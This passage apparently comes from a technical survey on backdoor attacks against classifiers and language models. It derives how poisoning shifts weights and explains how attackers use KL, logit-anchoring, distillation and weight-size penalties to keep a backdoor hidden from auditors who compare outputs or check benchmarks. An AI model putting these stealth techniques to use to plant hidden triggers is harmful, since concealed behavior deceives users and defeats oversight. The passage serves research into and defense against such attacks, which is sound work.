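The minus sign means the weights move in the direction that lowers the backdoor loss. A larger poisoning ratio $\rho$ moves them further. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ divides the movement in each direction by the curvature there, so the weights move further in directions where the clean loss is flatter. For a single weight with curvature $h$, the formula reduces to $\delta \approx -\rho\, g^*/h$. In the linear example, $h$ is $p(1-p)\,s^2$, which also controls forgetting.

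The approximation also gives the cost to clean behavior. Write $G$ for $g^{*\top} H^{-1} g^*$. The backdoor loss falls by about $\rho G$, and the clean loss rises by about $\rho^2 G/2$. If a working backdoor needs the backdoor loss to fall by $D$, then $\rho$ has to be about $D/G$, and

$$\text{rise in clean loss} \approx \frac{D^2}{2G}$$

So the damage is small when $G$ is large, which happens when the backdoor gradient is large and points in directions where the clean loss is flat. This leads to the two conditions that Zhang and colleagues give. The trigger should be strong, which makes the gradient large, and it should lie on low-variance features, such as a usually blank part of an image or an infrequent word. For logistic regression, they show that such features correspond to flat directions. (The feature's average also has to be close to zero. A new weight on a feature with the same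 large value in every review would shift every logit.)

Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the size of the weight change that a backdoor needs:

$$\|\delta\| \lesssim \frac{D}{\|g^*\|\cos\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $g^*$ and $H^{-1}g^*$. This limit shows that a backdoored solution can exist close to the clean weights, but not that its clean loss is low. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 whenever $g^*$ lies along one of the Hessian's principal directions, whether the clean loss is flat or steep there. The low-variance condition keeps the clean loss low.

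Measurements on CIFAR-10 support the claim that fine-tuning finds a backdoored model close to the clean one. Fine-tuning the clean model on the full training set plus poisoned examples moved its weights a distance of 2.1. A backdoored model trained from random starting weights ended up 44.1 away from the clean model. The attack success rate was above 99% in both cases.

But the film-review classifier fine-tuned on 64 sentences lost nearly 15 points of accuracy, so training does not always find a harmless solution even if one exists nearby. A likely reason is that $H$ describes the clean loss over all clean data, while the attacker's training uses only the 64 sentences. In logistic regression, 64 examples can create curvature in at most 64 directions. The loss on those examples is flat in every other direction, even one that matters a great deal for other reviews. Adding a penalty on changes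 to the clean logits recovered some of the lost accuracy.

### The clean-risk penalty

How bad the damage must be when clean inputs do come near the trigger is the subject of a theorem that Khilar cites in the paper on reading triggers from weights. According to the theorem, the attacker pays an unavoidable penalty in clean performance that grows with the density of clean data at the trigger. The result comes from Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. (Khilar's reference list gives the title of a different paper by Xun Xian, one of Wang's co-authors.)

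Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who can only poison data. The attacker takes a share $q$ of the training examples, shifts each one by the same fixed amount, and gives them all the target label. In the running example, the target label is "positive". Let $f(x)$ be the true probability that a clean review $x$ is negative, and let $u(x)$ be the share of training examples at $x$ that are poisoned. All the poisoned examples carry the label "positive", so the best possible prediction from the poisoned data is

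$$f_{\text{poisoned}}(x) = \bigl(1 - u(x)\bigr)\, f(x)$$

Suppose certain reviews are negative with a probability of 0.9. If 1% of the training examples that look like them are poisoned by being relabeled as positive, the best estimate of that probability falls only to 0.891. If half are poisoned, it falls to 0.45, and the classifier labels these reviews positive. A better learning algorithm would not prevent this, because it would fit the poisoned data more closely.

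The theorem turns this into a lower limit on the clean risk $R$, the average gap between the poisoned model's probabilities and the true ones on clean inputs:

$$R \ge C_1\,(q\,d)^{\beta} - C_2\, R_{\text{fit}}^{\,\alpha/\beta}$$

The density $d$ is the lowest density of clean inputs of the non-target class in a small region around the point one trigger-length from the center of that class, along the trigger's direction. $R_{\text{fit}}$ is the model's error in learning the poisoned data. The exponents depend on how the gap is measured, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive constants that don't depend on the amount of poison. For squared error, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, so the first term is proportional to $q^2d^2$ and quadruples when either the share of poison or the density doubles.

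For many standard learning methods, $R_{\text{fit}}$ approaches zero as the training set grows, leaving the first term as a lower bound on the clean risk. With little data, the right-hand side can be negative, in which case the bound gives no information.

Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the penalty. It depends on how many clean inputs lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from their class center, measured along the trigger's direction. In the linear example, that distance is 0.75. With $s = 0.1$, this is 7.5 standard deviations, and practically no clean reviews lie that far out. With $s = 1$, about 45% do, and the limit is too loose to be useful. The true penalty can lie anywhere between the two limits.

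For normally distributed data, the best direction for a trigger of a given length is the one in which clean data vary least. Even in that direction, the square of the trigger's length has to grow with the logarithm of the number of training examples, because the clean model improves with more data and the poisoned model has to improve at the same rate. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. Success here means only that the poisoned model's errors stay within some constant multiple of the clean model's as the data grow, and Peinemann and colleagues point out that this constant may be very large.

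The experiments support the predictions about trigger strength better than those about the penalty. In one test on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues raised the pixel value of a trigger patch from 15 to 30 on a scale of 255. The attack success rate rose from 87% to 99%, and clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93%. A stronger trigger can therefore improve both, though it is easier to see. In a simulation with two features, the trigger's direction strongly affected the error on triggered inputs but had little effect on the error on clean inputs.

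The theorem applies only to data poisoning, but an attacker who controls training still faces the conflict over ordinary inputs that happen to contain the trigger.

### Where deep networks may depart from the theory

These arguments mostly treat features as fixed. Zhang and colleagues derive the low-variance condition for logistic regression. Wang and colleagues allow $x$ to be the output of a network's earlier layers, but they assume poisoned training doesn't change those layers. In a deep network, training changes the features as well as the weights on them, so a trigger that is rare in the input may not be rare inside the model. A language model splits an unusual word into pieces that also occur in ordinary words. Khilar tried to disable a backdoor by removing the model's response to one piece of its trigger. The trigger still worked, and accuracy on untriggered prompts fell, which Khilar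 attributes to that piece's internal representation overlapping with those of ordinary tokens. The relevant $s$ is therefore the variation in the model's internal features, which may not be clear from word counts.

Deep networks can also learn a backdoor in weights that every input uses, with little effect on the clean task. Khilar's fine-tuning left the vectors that represent individual tokens unchanged, so the backdoor had to use weights that also process clean prompts, yet clean accuracy held. This is possible because a change to a weight matrix can affect inputs that point in one direction without affecting inputs at right angles to it. Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose work Peinemann and colleagues summarize, found something close to this in training, where the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task tend to be orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is close to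 zero.

The inverse-Hessian estimate has its own limits. It assumes that the clean weights sit at a minimum of the clean loss and that the move away from them is small. It also needs some curvature in every direction, since otherwise $H$ has no inverse. Large networks have many directions in which the clean loss is almost flat. The formula then predicts very large movements, which take the weights outside the region where the approximation holds. (The estimate also doesn't apply to cryptographic backdoors, whose builders construct the weights directly.)

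The proofs by Peinemann and colleagues cover networks with several layers, but only if the layers are very wide and have no bias terms (constants added at each layer). The results are most relevant to lazy training, in which the weights move so little from their random starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear model. For these networks, the proofs limit the average clean error but do not show that every clean output stays the same. When the researchers tested networks with three to five hidden layers, one poisoned example was enough to make the payload appear on every triggered input, with no significant increase in clean error. On CIFAR-10, however, the trigger pattern they added had a vector length about four times that of the largest clean input.

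## Penalties that tie outputs to the clean model

Fine-tuning on a handful of clean examples doesn't reliably find a backdoored model that behaves like the clean one, even when such a model exists close by. An attacker who controls the training can guide the search by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the clean model on a reference set of clean inputs, and it grows as their outputs move apart. The attacker minimizes

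$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\bigl(f(x), f^*(x)\bigr)$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean and triggered examples, $D$ is the reference set, $f$ and $f^*$ are the outputs of the clean and backdoored models, $d$ measures the distance between those outputs, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Published methods differ mainly in $d$ and in which clean model they use for $f$.

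The task loss already includes clean examples with correct labels, but those labels affect the model differently from the penalty. Suppose the clean classifier gives a sarcastic negative film review a 0.7 probability of being positive. The label pushes that probability toward 0, while the penalty pulls it back toward 0.7, so the penalty preserves the clean model's mistakes along with the rest of its behavior. The penalty also helps when the sample is very small. Fine-tuning on 64 sentences changes the weights even if none of the sentences contains a trigger, but the penalty is zero at the clean weights for every sample, so it never initiates such a change.

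### KL, anchoring and distillation

The KL penalty is the KL divergence between the clean model's probabilities $p$ and the backdoored model's probabilities $p^*$. Anchoring, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, penalizes the logit distance, $\sum_i (s_i^* - s_i)^2$. Distillation from a separate teacher uses the same squared difference, but the target logits come from some other clean model, which may have a different size or different starting weights. (Some papers also call it distillation when the teacher is the clean model itself.)

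Anchoring controls KL, and the link takes only a few lines to derive. Write $\epsilon_i = s_i^* - s_i$ for the change in each logit. From the softmax formula, the new probabilities are $p_i^* = p_i e^{\epsilon_i} / \sum_j p_j e^{\epsilon_j}$, and substituting them into the KL formula gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) = \log \sum_j p_j e^{\epsilon_j} - \sum_i p_i \epsilon_i$$

For small changes, the exponential and the logarithm expand to

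$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\sum_i p_i \epsilon_i^2 - \bigl(\sum_i p_i \epsilon_i\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \epsilon_i^2$$

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability under the clean model. A variance can't exceed the average square, which can't exceed the sum of squares, so KL is at most about half the sum of the squared logit changes. Zhang and colleagues call this bound tight, but KL is in fact at most a quarter of that sum, for changes of any size. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, which limits the exact expression to one eighth of the squared gap between the largest and smallest $\epsilon_i$. That squared gap is at most twice the sum of squares.

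When the review's probability of "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the gap between its two logits shrinks by 0.81. If each logit moves by half of that, the squared changes add up to 0.33, so the bound on the KL divergence is 0.08, and the actual value is 0.037.

The bound works in one direction only, because the logits can move a long way without any change in KL. Splitting the squared change into a common part and a remainder shows why. With $C$ classes and an average change of $\bar\epsilon$,

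$$\sum_i \epsilon_i^2 = C\,\bar\epsilon^{\,2} + \sum_i (\epsilon_i - \bar\epsilon)^2$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit of the clean model leaves KL at zero but gives an anchoring penalty of $Cc^2$, so anchoring also penalizes a change that doesn't affect the model's probabilities.

The two penalties also treat confident predictions differently. If fine-tuning moves the two logits by 1 in opposite directions, changing the gap between them by 2, the anchoring penalty is 2 for every review. The KL penalty depends on the clean model's confidence. For the same shift, KL is 0.43 if the clean model gave each label 50%, but only 0.004 if it gave one label 99.9% and the shift is toward the other.

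This difference affects what each penalty adds to ordinary training on clean data. For a linear model at the minimum of its clean loss, Zhang and colleagues show that a small change raises the average clean loss by the same variance expression that approximates KL. A KL penalty on the training examples thus multiplies the curvature $H$ of the clean loss by $1 + \lambda$, and the weight change that balances the clean and backdoor gradients becomes

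$$\delta \approx -\frac{\rho}{1+\lambda}\, H^{-1} g^*$$

In this idealized case, the KL penalty has no advantage over using fewer poisoned examples, because lowering the poisoning ratio $\rho$ can give the same $\delta$. The penalty is more useful when the clean weights don't minimize the loss on the attacker's sample or when the changes are large. Anchoring has an advantage even in the idealized case, because it also resists changes on inputs where the clean model has high confidence and the clean loss is almost flat.

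### The two directions of KL

The KL penalty $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, which puts the clean model $p$ first, mainly discourages the backdoored model $p^*$ from losing answers that are likely under the clean model. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$, is large when the backdoored model gives substantial probability to outputs that are almost impossible under the clean model. The two penalties are nearly equal when the change in outputs is small, but they can differ substantially when the payload leaks into clean inputs.

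Suppose the clean model gives the payload's first token a probability of one in a million on a certain clean prompt, and the backdoored model gives it 5%. If the other tokens keep their proportions, the KL is 0.05 nats with the clean model first and 0.49 nats with the backdoored model first. The two values swap if the clean model gives a token 5% and the backdoored model gives it one in a million. Putting the backdoored model first therefore penalizes false triggers more heavily, while putting the clean model first better protects the clean model's full range of answers.

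### The logit-anchoring study

Zhang and colleagues tested anchoring in 2021 on the same five tasks used to show how much damage a backdoor does when clean data is scarce. The attacker had 640 images or 64 sentences. Each pair of figures below gives the result for plain fine-tuning on clean and poisoned examples, then for the same training with anchoring.

| Task | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy of clean model (%) | KL from clean model | Correlation with clean model |
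|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.63 → 97.28 | 93.58 → 94.41 | 94.72 | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.697 → 0.859 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.30 → 94.10 | 75.90 → 78.30 | 78.79 | 0.273 → 0.046 | 0.775 → 0.916 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 90.05 → 88.39 | 53.39 → 55.42 | 66.27 | 0.684 → 0.573 | 0.705 → 0.741 |
| IMDB | 99.96 → 99.88 | 78.91 → 84.85 | 93.59 | 1.009 → 0.702 | 0.350 → 0.470 |
| SST-2 | 99.77 → 99.66 | 87.61 → 88.53 | 92.32 | 0.367 → 0.210 | 0.676 → 0.707 |

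Anchoring succeeded most clearly on CIFAR-10, where it cut the KL divergence to a fifth and recovered most of the lost accuracy, while lowering the attack success rate (ASR) by about a third of a point. The correlations imply that the share of test images whose classification switched between right and wrong fell from about 3.4% to 1.5%. An auditor with the clean model could still find disagreements, but would need more than twice as many images to find the same number. The anchored model's weights moved almost as far as the plain model's, so a much smaller weight change doesn't explain the improvement.

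The other rows are less favorable. On CIFAR-100, ASR fell by 2.2 points, nearly as much as accuracy rose. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the initial damage was among the worst, the penalty recovered only about a sixth of the lost accuracy, leaving the anchored model about 11 points less accurate than the clean model. A good result on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that anchoring works when the damage is severe. One likely reason for the gap is that 640 images provide about 64 per class on CIFAR-10 but only about three for each of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes.

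On IMDB, anchoring had the highest accuracy and the smallest logit distance of the methods tested, but not the lowest KL. Its KL was 0.702, compared with 0.534 for a method that limits the number of changed weights and 0.636 for one that protects the weights most important to the clean task. Anchoring minimizes squared logit changes, while KL weighs those changes by probability, so logit distance and KL can rank methods differently.

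(The study's logit distances need care as well. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain fine-tuning has a reported logit distance of 0.678 and a KL of 0.684, but if 0.678 were a sum over classes, KL could be at most 0.17. The published distances are probably averages over classes.)

The text results also vary considerably from run to run. When Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, mean accuracy on IMDB rose from 79.70% without anchoring to 89.38% with it, with standard deviations above two points. On SST-2 it rose from 83.30% to 87.20%. Both gains are larger than those in the table. The differences in accuracy were statistically significant on all five tasks, so we can be fairly confident that anchoring raises accuracy, but not of how much it does so on text.

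### What a different teacher preserves

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the target has to be the original clean model by replacing it with a smaller clean classifier, a larger one, and a separately trained one of the same design. They also tried anchoring the network's hidden-layer values along with the logits. All these runs used CIFAR-10 and 640 images.

| Penalty | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | KL from clean model | Correlation with clean model |
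|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.63 | 93.58 | 0.071 | 0.697 |
| Distillation, smaller teacher | 96.91 | 94.32 | 0.056 | 0.717 |
| Distillation, same design | 97.14 | 94.52 | 0.055 | 0.742 |
| Distillation, larger teacher | 96.84 | 94.33 | 0.059 | 0.739 |
| Hidden layers, every value counts equally | 97.79 | 93.75 | 0.070 | 0.702 |
| Hidden layers, every layer counts equally | 97.48 | 94.17 | 0.037 | 0.773 |
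| Logit anchoring | 97.28 | 94.41 | 0.014 | 0.859 |

Distilling from a separately trained teacher of the same design produced the most accurate backdoored model, slightly ahead of anchoring. However, that model's KL divergence from the original clean model was four times as high as with anchoring. The teacher makes different mistakes from the original, and a model trained to imitate it learns those mistakes instead. This kind of distillation can therefore satisfy an owner who checks only accuracy, but not one who compares the model's outputs with the original's on each input.

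Anchoring every hidden value had almost no effect on the outputs. The hidden layers contain many thousands of values and the output layer only ten, so an average over all of them gives the logits hardly any weight. Weighting the layers equally worked better but still fell well short of logit anchoring. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty on every hidden layer interferes with learning the backdoor, so the attacker has to use a weaker penalty.

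The starting point also affects the KL. A backdoored model trained from random weights on the full training set had a KL of 0.111 with the clean model as teacher and 0.193 without a teacher. Anchored fine-tuning from the clean weights on the same data gave 0.023.

### Choosing the weight of the penalty

If $\lambda$ is zero, only the task loss remains, and if it is very large, the best solution is the clean model itself, which has no backdoor. Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ between these extremes on their three image tasks. As expected, a larger $\lambda$ brought the backdoored model's outputs closer to the clean model's and, beyond a certain point, also reduced ASR.

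The penalty is computed without triggered inputs, but it still lowers ASR because the model uses the same weights for triggered and clean inputs. In the linear review classifier, the penalty's resistance to the backdoor grows with $s^2$, where $s$ is the typical amount of botanical vocabulary in a clean review. Forgetting grows at the same rate. When $s$ is small, the attacker can use a heavy penalty and keep the trigger, but if the trigger is made of common features, the attacker must give up either consistency or ASR.

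Zhang and colleagues recommend the penalty weight that gives the highest sum of clean accuracy and ASR. Because a point of either counts equally under this rule, the CIFAR-100 result is a slight improvement on plain fine-tuning. The rule also doesn't minimize KL. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, they used a much lighter penalty, and the anchored model's accuracy rose to 94.93%, slightly above the clean model's, but its KL was 0.023, compared with 0.014 when they used 640 images. The published KL figures are therefore not the lowest that anchoring can reach, and an attacker who cared more about input-by-input agreement could use a heavier penalty and accept a weaker trigger.

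### Clean knowledge preservation in vision-language models

The 2021 experiments involved classifiers, which give one answer per input. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied a KL penalty to models that write text about images. The attacker wants the model to insert a fixed phrase into an otherwise accurate caption whenever the image contains a small patch. The attacker has no access to the original training data and uses 3,000 image-text pairs from a different collection. The paper's "clean knowledge preservation" loss is the KL divergence between the clean and backdoored models' outputs on clean images, with the clean model's output as the first argument. Lyu's doctoral dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), includes the same method.

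The full method has two other parts. One is a loss on triggered images that keeps the rest of the caption faithful to the picture. The other shifts weight between clean and triggered examples during training, based on how well the model does on each. Lyu and colleagues tested the parts separately on a captioning task. CIDEr, the caption score in the last column, measures overlap with human-written captions.

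| Training | Payload on clean images | Payload on triggered images (ASR) | Caption score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | – | – | 113.5 |
| Ordinary loss | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 |
| Ordinary loss and KL penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.0 |
| Ordinary loss with shifting weights | 0.0% | 99.9% | 104.0 |
| Full method | 0.0% | 99.9% | 115.0 |
| Full method, with ordinary clean loss in place of KL | 98.3% | 99.8% | 109.5 |

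The KL penalty erased the backdoor completely when it was added by itself. The anchoring study found a milder form of the same trade-off, with ASR falling by at most 2.2 points. The penalty and the backdoor can coexist, since the full method includes the same KL term and has an ASR of 99.9%. The outcome depends on the balance between the two tasks, and a badly chosen balance can eliminate either the side effects or the whole attack.

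With the ordinary loss alone, the payload appeared on nearly every triggered image but also on 63% of clean ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a paper on building models with known flaws for research, checks for such failures by also measuring the target behavior after removing the trigger.

Two features of the ablation weaken it as evidence for the KL penalty. First, judging by the loss formulas, replacing both added losses with ordinary losses should give the same loss, up to a constant factor, as using shifting weights alone. Yet the payload appeared on 98.5% of clean images in the run with both replacements and on none in the run with shifting weights alone. Either the runs differed in some other way or the results vary widely. Second, the caption score fell only from 113.5 to 109.5, but an extra phrase in 98% of captions should lower it far more. The evaluators may have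 removed the phrase before scoring, although the paper describes doing so only for triggered images.

Lyu and colleagues also replaced KL with other distance measures in the full method. The caption score on clean images was 110.5 with Jensen-Shannon divergence, 103.6 with mean squared error and 2.2 with cosine similarity, while ASR stayed at 99.8% or above. Squared error did worse than KL. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so a squared error on logits would give most of its weight to tokens that neither model would ever choose. This result doesn't contradict the anchoring study, which used KL as a measure and not as a training penalty. Lyu and colleagues changed only the distance measure, so the results may partly reflect which measure happened to suit the existing balance of losses.

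On other captioning data, the full method again stayed close to the clean model, scoring 135.1 against the clean model's 134.7 on one collection and 93.0 against 95.2 on another. Scores for answering questions about images dropped more, from 45.0 to 39.4 on one test and from 66.1 to 60.9 on another. The payload appeared on 2.1% and 0.7% of clean inputs, respectively.

Most of these are average scores, which don't measure agreement with the clean model. For a sample of clean images, Lyu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the meanings of the two models' captions, and it classified 90% of the pairs as similar. It classified the other 10% as different, even though the backdoored model's average caption score was slightly higher than the clean model's. GPT-4 was sometimes too strict. For example, it classified two girls "playing in the grass" and "dancing in the grass" as different. Without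 the same comparison between two clean models, it isn't clear how much of the 10% comes from the backdoor.

### KL penalties in language models

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) used a KL penalty in an attack on language models that is triggered when a user fine-tunes the model on their own harmless data, rather than by any input. Until then, the penalty keeps the model's outputs on a clean dataset close to those of a reference copy. In one scenario, the payload was unsolicited advertising, which appeared in 0.3% of the attacked models' answers before fine-tuning and in none of the ordinary models' answers.

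The penalty did not preserve the models' general abilities. On Phi-2, the advertising attack reduced the score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 76.3 to 66.5, and on the MMLU exam from 39.9 to 35.4. In another scenario, fine-tuning removed the safeguards of Llama-3.2-3B. Before fine-tuning, the attacked model scored only 0.4 points lower on MMLU, but 12.1 points lower on grade-school math and 14.0 lower on programming, while its ARC score was 6.8 points higher. A tester who ran only MMLU would have found the model almost unchanged. The reference data mixed examples related to the payload with general high-quality text, so math and code may have had less protection, though the attack's other loss terms could also explain the drop. Li and colleagues add that the method takes a lot of computation and that they tested it only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

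*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar penalty to build research models with hidden behaviors. The training data includes prompts with the right trigger, a wrong trigger or no trigger. The model learns the hidden behavior from the first group, and a KL penalty holds it close to the base model on the other two. The penalty uses KL(new model ‖ base model), which penalizes leaked payloads more heavily than the reverse. The wrong triggers matter because a penalty on ordinary prompts alone can't teach the model to distinguish the right trigger from similar ones.

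Defenders also use these penalties. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) repairs a backdoored language model by training it to refuse harmful requests with and without the suspected trigger. It preserves the rest of the model's behavior with KL constraints on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger. The repair starts from a single reported failure, so the constraints would not target a second backdoor with an unrelated trigger. Another defense, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), compared KL on the model's full output distributions with ordinary training on harmless answers. KL generalized better to attacks that the defense had not trained on. The paper speculates that this is because a full distribution is harder to match with small local adjustments.

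### What the penalty leaves free

A penalty of zero guarantees matching outputs only on the reference set. With 64 sentences and two labels, anchoring fixes only 128 numbers, while BERT has about 110 million adjustable weights. The backdoor depends on this freedom because triggered inputs are not in the reference set, but it also allows accidental changes on topics, languages and formats that the set leaves out. An evaluator looking for these changes should therefore test inputs that an attacker was unlikely to have collected.

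Long answers are another gap. A language-model penalty usually compares next-token predictions on existing texts, and small differences accumulate when the model writes its own. For whole answers, KL follows a chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{answers}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_t^*)\bigr]$$

The average at each position $t$ is over partial answers written by the clean model. If the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token, the limit that Tanveer used for low drift, it adds up to 10 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens. The clean model would then typically assign its own answer about 22,000 times the probability that the backdoored model does. The backdoored model's answers will often be different, but not necessarily worse.

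The sum also holds only when the clean model wrote the beginnings. If the reference texts come from people, the penalty compares the two models on text that neither would have produced. Once the backdoored model writes an unusual sentence, it continues from a beginning that the reference set may not cover. The captions and short answers that Lyu and colleagues tested leave little room for such drift.

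An output penalty doesn't determine how the model arrives at its outputs. Many different internal activations lead to the same logits, so two models can agree on every reference input and still process those inputs differently. A defender who can inspect activations may see a change that the outputs don't reveal, but this depends on the measure used. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports that, in its own backdoored models, the cosine similarity of internal representations is a poor predictor of similar behavior.

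## Limits on which weights change and by how much

An attacker can also limit side effects by restricting the weight change itself. The restriction can apply to the size of the change, the number of weights that change, or their location in the network. Write $\delta_i$ for the change in weight $i$. The usual measure of size is the norm:

$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A limit on the L2 norm of the weight change doesn't limit how many weights change or which ones. Changing one weight by 1 gives a norm of 1, and so does changing a million weights by 0.001 each, wherever they are in the model.

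A weight left at its clean value is the same for every input, whereas an output penalty applies only to the reference set. However, weight limits control behavior indirectly, since two weight changes of the same size can affect clean inputs very differently.

### Penalties on the size of the change

The L2 penalty adds the squared norm to the task loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2$$

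Zhang and colleagues credit Garg and colleagues (2020) with showing that a model with a working backdoor can have weights close to those of the clean model. Garg and colleagues used either this penalty or projected gradient descent, which moves the weights back whenever they go beyond a fixed distance from the clean weights.

The L2 penalty treats all weights alike, though the model's behavior on clean inputs depends much more on some than on others. Suppose the backdoor in the review classifier requires a total change of 1, which the attacker can divide between a weight on the rare botanical word and a weight on a feature that most reviews share. The curvature of the clean loss is 0.01 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

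| Solution | Change in rare-word weight | Change in common-feature weight | Norm | Rise in clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least damage | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Smallest norm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.126 |

The solution with the smaller norm does about 25 times as much damage. The same thing happens in the approximation that gave $\delta \approx -\rho H^{-1}g^*$ for ordinary fine-tuning. With an L2 penalty, the movement along a direction with curvature $h_i$ becomes

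$$\delta_i \approx -\frac{\rho\, g_i^*}{h_i + \lambda}$$

An L2 penalty reduces weight movement most where $h_i$ is small, which is where movement does the least harm. If the attacker then raises the poisoning ratio $\rho$ to restore the trigger's strength, the clean loss generally ends up higher than without the penalty. The penalty is therefore counterproductive when the attacker has enough clean examples to estimate the clean loss accurately, but it can still help when the attacker has too few.

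Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes more heavily in weights that are important to the clean task. It comes from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. Its usual form is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

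$F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, which measures how sensitive the clean model's log probabilities are to that weight. The average is over clean inputs $x$ and labels $y$ drawn from the clean model's own predictions. For the trigger weight in the linear review classifier, $F_i$ is $p(1-p)\,s^2$, the same quantity that controls forgetting. If $s$, the variation in botanical vocabulary across clean reviews, is ten times as large, the penalty for the same weight change is a hundred times as large.

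EWC is closely related to the KL penalty. For small weight changes, the KL divergence between the two models is about $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j$. The terms with $i\neq j$ capture how pairs of weights act together, and EWC drops them. Suppose two words always appear together in clean reviews. Raising one word's weight by 1 and lowering the other's by 1 leaves every clean output unchanged, but EWC penalizes this as heavily as raising both by 1, which shifts the logit by 2 in reviews that contain the words. EWC also needs clean data to estimate $F_i$, so it may give too little protection to weights that matter mainly for inputs missing from the sample.

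### Small weight changes and small behavior changes

The 2021 anchoring study reports, in a table, the norm of the weight change alongside each model's behavior on CIFAR-10. All the runs in the table started from the clean weights. The "surgery" method limits how many weights change.

| Clean data | Method | Norm | KL from clean model | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 images | No restriction | 1.510 | 0.071 | 97.63 | 93.58 |
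| 640 images | L2 penalty | 0.879 | 0.063 | 93.48 | 93.68 |
| 640 images | EWC | 1.420 | 0.059 | 95.20 | 93.81 |
| 640 images | Surgery | 1.449 | 0.055 | 97.67 | 93.89 |
| 640 images | Logit anchoring | 1.331 | 0.014 | 97.28 | 94.41 |
| Full training set | No restriction | 2.109 | 0.051 | 99.35 | 94.79 |
| Full training set | L2 penalty | 1.096 | 0.053 | 98.21 | 94.22 |
| Full training set | EWC | 2.067 | 0.051 | 98.35 | 94.25 |
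| Full training set | Surgery | 1.852 | 0.363 | 99.43 | 94.39 |
| Full training set | Logit anchoring | 2.233 | 0.023 | 99.32 | 94.93 |

With 640 images, the L2 penalty kept the norm of the weight change a third smaller than anchoring did, but its KL divergence was more than four times as high. It also lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about four points, while anchoring barely lowered it. With the full training set, anchoring moved the weights furthest and still had the lowest KL divergence. The L2 penalty nearly halved the norm without reducing KL divergence, and both accuracy and ASR fell. This fits the prediction that an L2 penalty doesn't help when the attacker has plenty of clean data.

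(The KL of 0.363 for surgery is hard to interpret. By squared difference, that model's probabilities were slightly closer to the clean model's than those of the unrestricted model. Either a few images with extreme disagreements dominate the average, or the published figure is wrong.)

A norm in the forties suggests that training found a different solution from the clean model's, but a norm of 1 or 2 is weak evidence of how closely the behavior matches. Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoored models from random starting weights. An L2 penalty on the distance from the clean weights reduced that distance from 44.10 to 1.448 and the KL from 0.193 to 0.050. But EWC reached almost the same KL, 0.055, at a distance of 9.075. Distilling from the clean model also lowered the KL, even though it increased the distance to 49.47.

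Limiting the size of weight changes also helped little on harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, neither the L2 penalty nor EWC recovered any of the accuracy that unrestricted fine-tuning lost. On IMDB, the L2 penalty recovered 1.3 of the nearly 15 points lost, and EWC recovered 4.1.

A tight enough limit removes the backdoor. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a malicious participant's model with a penalty on its distance from the joint model. At three increasingly strict settings, the attack success rate was 92.7%, 83.4% and 3.8% when the server simply averaged the updates. A server that compared the updates with one another rejected every malicious update even at the strictest setting, so keeping an update small doesn't necessarily prevent its detection.

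### Limits on the number of changed weights

Training can't directly minimize the number of changed weights because that count has no useful gradient. A common substitute is the L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i|\delta_i|$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to weight $i$. The size of its gradient stays the same however small a change becomes, so many weights return exactly to their clean values. The L2 penalty's gradient shrinks with the change, which leaves nearly every weight slightly altered.

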